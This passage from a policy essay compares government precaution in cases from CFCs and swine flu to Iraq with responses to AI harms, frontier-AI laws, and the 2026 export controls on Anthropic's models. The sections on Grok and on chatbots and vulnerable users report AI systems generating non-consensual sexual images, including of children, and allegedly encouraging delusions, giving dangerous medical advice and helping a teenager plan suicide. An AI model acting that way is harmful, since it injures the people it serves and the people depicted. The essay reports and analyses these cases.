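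CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. The EPA expected to decide in 1979 whether to control these uses, but it issued no rules to cut overall production until August 1988. By then British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the United States and 22 other countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The government had acted early on CFCs where they were easy to replace, but waited for much stronger evidence before it tackled the rest.

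Most of the US government's delay in limiting lead, a known harm, came before the EPA was created in 1970. The new agency limited lead within three years and banned CFC sprays, whose harm was still uncertain, within eight. This suggests that giving a capable agency the legal power to act can speed up both reaction to known harms and precaution against uncertain ones, which fits well with the idea that the two share a cause. The government's slowness on lead and speed on CFCs is therefore weaker evidence against the track-record argument than it first appears.

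How early an agency could act also depended heavily on the law. The courts allowed the EPA to limit lead as a precaution, but in 1980 the Supreme Court held that OSHA had to show a "significant risk" before regulating benzene. Anyone who judged the whole US government by one of these agencies in 1980 would have been wrong about the other.

### Genes, asteroids and the year 2000

A good example of American precaution began with scientists who restricted their own work. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. Such experiments had not hurt anyone, and nobody knew whether they would. After a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975,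 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 that banned the most worrying experiments and required more secure laboratories for others.

Some biologists thought the danger was imaginary, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, soon regretted it. The rules slowed research and made it more expensive. But the institutes could impose them without a new law, because they could withhold grants from laboratories that disobeyed. They relaxed the rules within a few years, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

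Wiener's theory that societies neglect catastrophes they have never experienced does not fully explain how the US government has handled asteroids. In 1998 NASA committed to finding, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. It reached the target a few years late, on a budget of a few million dollars a year and with hardly any opposition. However, people had been vividly reminded of the danger in 1994, when a comet struck Jupiter and left scars as wide as the Earth. Congress later told NASA to find 90% of the much more numerous asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. Congress provided too little money for the better telescopes this required, and NASA had found fewer than half of these asteroids by the deadline.

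Governments also prepared for the year 2000, when computers that stored only the last two digits of a year might mistake 2000 for 1900. In February 1998, President Clinton appointed a council to coordinate the work. The federal government spent more than $8 billion on repairs, and the country as a whole spent about $100 billion. Some companies feared that admitting to faults would invite lawsuits, so Congress gave them limited legal protection.

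Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Italy and other countries that had done far less to prepare also had few problems, so people still argue about how much of the money spent elsewhere was necessary. The Y2K bug is a poor precedent for a speculative risk because programmers knew the cause, could test a machine by setting its clock forward, and had a fixed deadline.

### Pandemics, from too much action to too little

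In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. By late March, President Ford had decided to vaccinate the entire population and asked Congress for $135 million, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," Ford said.

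The gamble was reasonable on the evidence at the time. As far as scientists knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and the flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion. Spending $135 million to avoid a loss of that size would be worthwhile if there were just a 2% chance of a pandemic that the vaccine would prevent.

But officials gave little attention to alternatives. One of the government's vaccine advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. The committee never properly discussed this, because the head of the Center for Disease Control thought that distribution would then take too long. His concern was reasonable, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the outbreaks became massive. British researchers later gave the virus to six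 volunteers, and the worst result was minor symptoms in four of them, but the programme went ahead.

The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. Vaccinated people developed the syndrome several times as often as unvaccinated people. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid another $83 million to people who sued. Storing the vaccine would have been the kind of option Sunstein recommends for uncertain disasters. It would have cost nearly as much at first but avoided the injuries.

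Thirty years later, the United States had the opposite problem. In November 2005, as bird flu spread in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and the government added to its stockpile of masks and drugs. It handed out tens of millions of masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. When Covid arrived in 2020, hospitals ran short of masks. Few people had argued against preparing, but masks competed for money every year with needs that were more pressing at the time.

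### Pre-emption on poor evidence

The case for invading Iraq in March 2003 closely resembled the case for environmental precaution. Wiener's 2014 slides put the two side by side. In January 2002 the European Environment Agency wrote that "forestalling disasters usually requires acting before there is strong proof of harm". That June, President Bush told cadets at West Point, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long."

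The Bush administration feared that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, was seeking nuclear ones, and might give them to terrorists. In September 2002, Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, asked whether there were any new facts and what war would lead to. A US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, said afterwards that his team had found only that Iraq couldn't account for its whole arsenal, and that the US government had treated missing weapons as existing ones. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

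A government can act early, at enormous cost, and be badly wrong, as the United States was when it invaded Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration had earlier withdrawn from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a danger for which the evidence was much better. In a 2007 article, Cass Sunstein pointed out that the war had already cost the United States more than the protocol had been expected to. He argued that Americans saw terrorism as an immediate threat to themselves, which they could easily picture after the attacks of September 2001 and blame on identifiable enemies. By contrast, he argued, they expected action on climate change to benefit mostly foreigners and future generations.

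If Sunstein is right, a government's readiness to act early depends much more on how a danger looks to voters than on the strength of the evidence. A government could then neglect a slow loss of control over AI but overreact to an AI threat that it could blame on a foreign rival.

### How often governments raise false alarms

Hansen and Tickner wanted to find out how often precaution turns out to be unnecessary. They collected 88 cases from writers who had accused governments of regulating too much, and kept those in which a government had regulated a suspected risk and scientists had since concluded with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk wasn't real.

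Only four of the 88 cases proved to be false alarms. They were the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, a 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because of a plant disease that did less damage than officials expected. In about a third of the cases, the danger was real. In another third, scientists still disagreed. In many of the rest, governments had never regulated the supposed danger, or critics had considered only one part of it.

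Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But they looked only at accusations of overregulation, so their figure of four out of 88 doesn't show how often precautions in general prove needless. Their test also favours precaution, because a rule against a harmless product doesn't count as a mistake while scientists disagree about the product. Cambridge Network also published a criticism that "high confidence" was the reviewers' own subjective judgement. And because Hansen and Tickner covered only health and the environment, their list leaves out the false alarm over Iraq, probably the most damaging of the period.

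The review is more useful on particular cases. Cochrane blames overcautious regulators for stifling nuclear power, but Hansen and Tickner note that American utilities had already delayed 57 of 191 planned plants by a year or more by September 1974, nearly five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand caused much of the industry's decline.

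One precaution that worked without a ban concerned nitrites, which protect bacon and other cured meats from botulism. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites could form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but a ban might have caused deaths from food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead told producers to use less nitrite and to combine it with an additive that blocked the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of the department's monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the compounds.

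### What the successes had in common

Cost is the clearest difference between the successes and the failures. Companies could replace CFCs in hairspray with something cheaper, and the first asteroid survey cost less than many road junctions. When the next step was expensive, as with replacing CFCs in refrigerators and finding smaller asteroids, the government stalled. The year 2000 computer repairs were made despite their expense, but the firms and agencies that paid for them were mostly protecting their own computers.

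In the successful cases, an agency also had the job and the power to act. The National Institutes of Health controlled the grants, NASA had a numerical target, and three agencies could ban aerosols without a new law from Congress. No agency had comparable power over tobacco until 2009. Opposition in the successful cases was also weaker or divided, as when Johnson Wax broke with the rest of its industry.

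Officials usually also had some way to check the danger. Chemists could test parts of the ozone theory in a laboratory, and astronomers could count asteroids. Much less was known about the dangers of DNA research when the rules on it were written, but those rules were easy to relax. The injections given under Ford's vaccination programme, however, could not be undone.

Frontier AI resembles the successes on some of these points. It has few developers, and laboratories can test for some of the dangers. But the developers have no cheap substitute for their main product, and their combined resources are far greater than those of the five American firms that made CFCs in 1978.

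These cases show that a government can be slow on known harms and still take some precautions early, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often that happens, because they are famous cases rather than a random sample. People remember the aerosol ban because the theory behind it proved correct and the scientists who proposed it won a Nobel Prize. They are much less likely to remember a small precaution that prevented a disaster without anyone noticing, or an uncertain danger that officials ignored and that came to nothing. Almost all the cases are also American, and several date from the 1970s, when Congress was unusually willing to give agencies new powers.

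## How governments have responded to documented AI harms

Congress took more than seven years to make publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime, but New York regulated companion chatbots about two years after a newspaper first linked a chatbot to a death. The table compares the delays for these two harms and for biased automated decisions, in calendar months from the first prominent report of each.

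| Harm and government | First prominent report | First law written for it | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, US federal government | December 2017 | May 2025 (7 years 5 months) | First conviction, April 2026 (8 years 4 months) |
| Chatbots and vulnerable users, US states | March 2023 | New York, May 2025 (2 years 2 months) | Kentucky's lawsuit, January 2026 (2 years 10 months) |
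| Automated decisions, Colorado | May 2016 | May 2024 (8 years) | None yet; a replacement law starts in January 2027 (10 years 8 months) |
| Automated decisions, European Union | May 2016 | June 2024 (8 years 1 month) | None yet; the main duties start in December 2027 (11 years 7 months) |

The starting dates are debatable. In 1988, long before ProPublica studied COMPAS, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's, a London medical school, had screened applicants with a program that marked down women and people with non-European names. Counting from that case would add 28 years to the delay on automated decisions. But older laws against discrimination already covered what the school had done, so the commission didn't need an AI law. The table leaves out such laws, which makes people look less protected than they were.

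### The Take It Down Act

A US senator introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018, a year after the first article about them, but it did not become law. Virginia extended its law on non-consensual intimate images to deepfakes in July 2019, and in 2020 South Korea made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes. Congress was slow even compared with other legislatures facing the same problem, so its seven-year delay is more informative than it would be if they had all waited that long.

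Congress passed the Take It Down Act quickly once it was introduced. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Civil-liberties groups warned that people would misuse its removal rule against lawful posts, but hardly anyone in Congress voted against it, and the House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2. Nearly all of the delay came before the bill was written. Melania Trump and teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude images of them campaigned for it, which seems to have led Congress to prioritize an idea that was already popular.

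Prosecutors could use the act's criminal provisions at once, and in April 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under them. Platforms had a year to prepare for their main duty, removing an image within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty took effect in May 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The act therefore did not yet require X to take images down when the Grok scandal broke in January 2026.

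### The Grok episode

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and built it into X, his social network. Branch (2026), who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, writes in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* that Grok was already producing explicit images of people without their consent in August 2024. By mid-2025, X users were asking it to remove women's clothes in photographs. Branch adds that technical experts had warned the White House that Grok's protections were below industry norms.

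Such requests became a craze in late December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images within days. At least 23,000 images showed children, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Governments responded as follows in 2026:

- 2 January: Paris prosecutors added the deepfakes to an existing investigation of X.
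- 5 January: Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gave X four days to explain how it was protecting British users.
- 10 and 11 January: Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok. Both let it return within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards.
- 12 January: Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom (2026).
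- 15 January: X said it had stopped Grok's account from making intimate images of people. The same day, Britain's justice minister signed the regulations that made creating such images a crime from 6 February.
- 26 January: The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
- 3 February: French authorities searched X's Paris offices, and Britain's data-protection regulator opened its own investigation.
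- 7 May: The Paris prosecutor announced that investigating judges would take charge of the French case. Musk had failed to appear for questioning in April, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).
- 14 October: Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content, after X fixed a fault in the age checks that protect children from pornography.
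- 2 December: The EU began to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The regulators opened cases within weeks but have been slow to finish them. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), nine months after opening the case. The European Commission's case was still undecided on 3 December. American police, by contrast, have arrested several users for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn on the website Techdirt.

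Grok kept making the images in the meantime. Reuters journalists found that it would still sexualise pictures of people even when told that those people hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that another investigation, in June, found Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women.

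Britain's Online Safety Act also had a gap, because it mainly covers what users share with one another and what they find through searches. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could therefore investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app.

The EU's law had no such gap, at least on Vergnolle's reading. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce risks in their services before anyone is hurt. X had published three annual risk reports, and none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". This matters for promises of early action because the EU already had a precautionary rule, and it failed when X left its most dangerous product out of the reports and no regulator made it redo them.

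The US federal government did very little to restrain Grok and went on using it. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and some senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. But Branch reports that the Department of Energy was testing Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, before finishing its risk assessment. Shortly after the scandal, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon would run Grok on its classified networks. White House guidance tells agencies to stop using a high-impact AI system if they can't reduce its risks. Branch found no sign that agencies had paused to reassess, though he is an advocate and they may have had reasons they didn't publish.

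Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* attributes the poor result to a lack of international channels, not a lack of political will. xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal, and no country could make it do more elsewhere. This explains why people in some countries could still make the images, but not why Ofcom and the Commission, which both have power over X in their own jurisdictions, have taken so long to decide. Ofcom says it must give X a full chance to respond and that such cases typically take months. Vergnolle points to intense pressure from the Trump administration on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly.

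### Chatbots and vulnerable users

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. The first widely known American case was that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use.

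In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT made matters worse, since many people who turn to it are already in distress.

Some American states legislated quickly. In May 2025, seven months after the Setzer lawsuit, New York required companies that offer AI companions to watch for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The chatbots must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California passed a similar law in October 2025 that lets injured people sue. Colorado followed with the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act, and its attorney general has proposed rules that would take effect in January 2027.

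States have also used older consumer-protection law. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

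Private lawsuits seem to have changed the products before any state enforced a new law. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and early in 2026 it agreed to settle with several families. Families could sue because each case had a known victim, a record of the conversations and an identifiable defendant. Most women shown in deepfakes didn't know who had made the images, and nobody can sue over a loss of control that hasn't happened.

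### Colorado's postponed law

ProPublica's study of COMPAS started a debate about how to define bias. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't both meet that standard and wrongly flag the same share of each group. Legislators who want to ban biased tools therefore have to choose a definition of bias, whereas they faced no such choice with deepfakes.

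Colorado passed America's first broad law on AI harms in May 2024. It told companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and to assess their systems for it. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but worried about the burden on business, and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on a revision at a special session in August 2025, so they postponed the law to the end of June 2026. President Trump criticised the law in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and xAI sued over the Colorado law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

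Colorado repealed its AI law on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, and passed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain the system's role and let the person correct false data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower than the old one. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change more favorably, as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world effects. The replacement drops the general duty of care that had made the original law ambitious.

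Colorado may enforce even the replacement law lightly at first, since its attorney general has said that he will initially concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce considers this insufficient and wants at least 12 months between the final rules and any duty to follow them. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a statement of policy doesn't bind future enforcement. People whom an algorithm has turned down for a job could object to the statement for the same reason.

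### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for most of these systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

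The Commission's main reason was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards for complying. Many member states had also been late to choose the authorities that would enforce the duties. The Commission also wanted to cut costs for European companies, after years of complaints that regulation was holding them back. The missing standards were a real obstacle, since companies would have had to guess what the law required. But the Commission had asked for the standards in 2023, so it had time to anticipate the problem.

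The package also shows that the EU can act faster when it chooses to. After the Grok scandal, legislators used the same Omnibus to add the ban on sexual deepfake tools, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual sales. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available in the EU on 3 December, but the ban had taken effect only the day before.

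EU law has restricted important decisions made entirely by computer since a 1995 directive, long before the AI Act. These restrictions didn't prevent the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch data-protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in December 2021, after many of the families had fallen into debt.

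### Missing laws, weak enforcement and postponement

Congress was slow to legislate on deepfakes, which fits the versions of the track-record argument that blame short-sighted politicians or a clogged legislature. The delay is much weaker evidence about officials who can act without a new law.

Even a regulator with ample powers can take most of a year to reach a first finding against a company like X, which makes slow enforcement more worrying for frontier AI. Enforcement has also been weak in New York City, which since July 2023 has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. City officials checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Firms that see these results may reasonably doubt that they would be penalized for breaking a rule on frontier models.

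Of the three kinds of delay, postponement is the strongest evidence against a promise of early action. Legislators in Colorado and Brussels had already agreed on the harm, written a law and set a date, but they postponed the date as it approached and businesses worked out what compliance would cost. British ministers similarly took months to bring the deepfake offence into force. A government that promises safeguards against self-improving AI will face the same temptation when the safeguards are about to take effect, and the companies affected will have much more money at stake.

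But neither postponement extended to frontier models. The EU delayed its rules for hiring and lending tools but kept those for general-purpose models with systemic risk. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026 while Colorado's law was on hold. This doesn't fit the expectation that a government slow to act on known harms will be even slower on uncertain ones, but it may only mean that rules for a handful of developers meet less resistance than rules for every employer and bank.

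The opponents are sometimes the same, however. xAI, a frontier developer, has sued to block Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology and has also challenged Colorado's law. If such lawsuits delay state laws on present harms, they could also delay state laws on future harms.

### Where governments were quick

Governments have acted fastest when everyone already agreed that the harm was wrong and an official already had the power to respond. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* makes this point about the first weeks of the Grok episode. Regulators didn't have to persuade anyone that child abuse images are harmful, so they could apply existing prohibitions to a new way of making them. According to the article, rules for less familiar risks will probably move much more slowly, because people haven't yet agreed on which of those harms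 matter. On this account, the quick action against Grok gives little reason to expect early action on dangers that are still in dispute.

Legislatures can also act quickly after a scandal. In August 2024 South Koreans learned that users of the messaging app Telegram were trading sexual deepfakes of students, teachers and soldiers. By the end of September the National Assembly had made it a crime even to possess or watch them. But a law written quickly may not survive in court. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, detests nudification apps but thinks Minnesota drafted its ban so broadly that it is clearly unconstitutional. If a court agrees, victims there will have to wait for a second law.

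In February 2023, a month before the Belgian death became public, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika, an app that offers users a virtual friend, to stop processing Italians' data. The authority cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, including sexual replies unsuitable for minors. It needed no new law and no proof that the app had injured anyone, because the company had no lawful basis for handling children's data. Two years later, it fined the company €5 million.

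## How governments have acted on AI risks that have not yet materialised

By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws to prevent disasters that frontier models had not yet caused. Congress had passed none, but in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models within a day. These measures show that governments sometimes act before a catastrophe. But most of them cost companies little, and the export controls, which cost Anthropic a great deal, lasted less than three weeks.

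### Laws for frontier developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Since August 2025, developers of new models like these have had to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is greater, and can order it to restrict a model or take it off the market.

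California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

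SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it doesn't forbid them to release one that poses an unreasonable risk. Each company writes and publishes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. That is stronger than the voluntary commitments of 2023, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks.

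New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers of about the same size. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of both provisions before signing the act that December.

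Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. It resembles the other two state laws but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An outside auditor could notice that a company's framework is vague or that the company ignores it.

The fines in California and New York are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and it is negligible for Google. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is a much more serious threat, and neither state has a comparable power.

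### Export controls on chips

Export controls are the fastest legal power any government has used on frontier AI. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It said China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces and abuse human rights, so the controls were partly a reaction to what China was already doing. They were also meant to hold back military AI that nobody had yet built.

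Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rulemaking procedure. Commerce officials could therefore put parts of the 2022 rule into force immediately and ask for public comments afterwards, whereas OSHA has taken nearly eight years on average to issue a workplace safety standard. Commerce can act even faster by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a particular kind of export. Nvidia received one about its best chips in August 2022, several weeks before the general rule.

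These powers avoid three of the usual causes of delay, though they don't give the government any experts. The procedure is short, officials don't have to prove that anyone has been injured, and companies can hardly lobby against a letter because they don't know it is coming.

Officials can also lift export controls as easily as they impose them. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the far more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

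The AI Diffusion Rule lasted an even shorter time. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to control worldwide exports of chips and of the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Trump's officials withdrew the rule in May 2025, saying that it had "stifled American innovation". They promised a replacement, but *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, pointed out that nobody knew what form it would take or when it would arrive.

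### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

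Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version. Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality.

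The Commerce Department gave little explanation. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis doubtful. Officials cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries including Russia and China, but they applied it to foreigners from every country and didn't identify any military use that the models made possible.

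It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even if it happens inside the United States. But people who use Fable receive only answers to their questions, not the model's code or weights. The department itself said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release.

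Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. The regulations on releases to foreigners do not cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

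Officials would have had a better legal basis if they had kept the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have added model weights to the list of controlled items. The administration had to improvise 13 months after it dismissed this early precaution as a burden on innovation.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. Amazon had apparently reported a way around Fable's safeguards, but the government had no formal test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. PYMNTS quoted him as saying that because officials had dismissed the risks, there had been "no hiring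 of experts that you need to do this work".

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable returned the next day. Several news outlets thought the government had given in to industry complaints and fears that foreign rivals would catch up, but officials never said so, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The Commerce Department published no standard, so outsiders cannot check whether it lifted the controls because the models had become safe enough or because the controls had become too unpopular.

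The episode changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. The government approved a general release about two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. A commentator in *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group friendlier to industry and the right, reached the same conclusion.

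Companies therefore expect the administration to enforce its wishes, which helps make a promise credible, but they don't know what it will enforce. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) observed that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) says the lesson for American developers is that the government can suspend their main products with little warning.

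A formal licensing system would be more stable, but the president can't create one alone. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. Even the Center for American Progress, which accuses Trump of using government power against his enemies, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with disclosure and judicial review.

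Kapoor and Narayanan had worried that a federal government bad at ordinary lawmaking would turn to emergency powers. In June 2026 the government acted early and crudely, using a national-security power that Congress had designed for other purposes.

### Voluntary commitments

Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming safety failures.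 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the companies on 3 December and agreed some:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
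- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January, in the White House's wording, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes.

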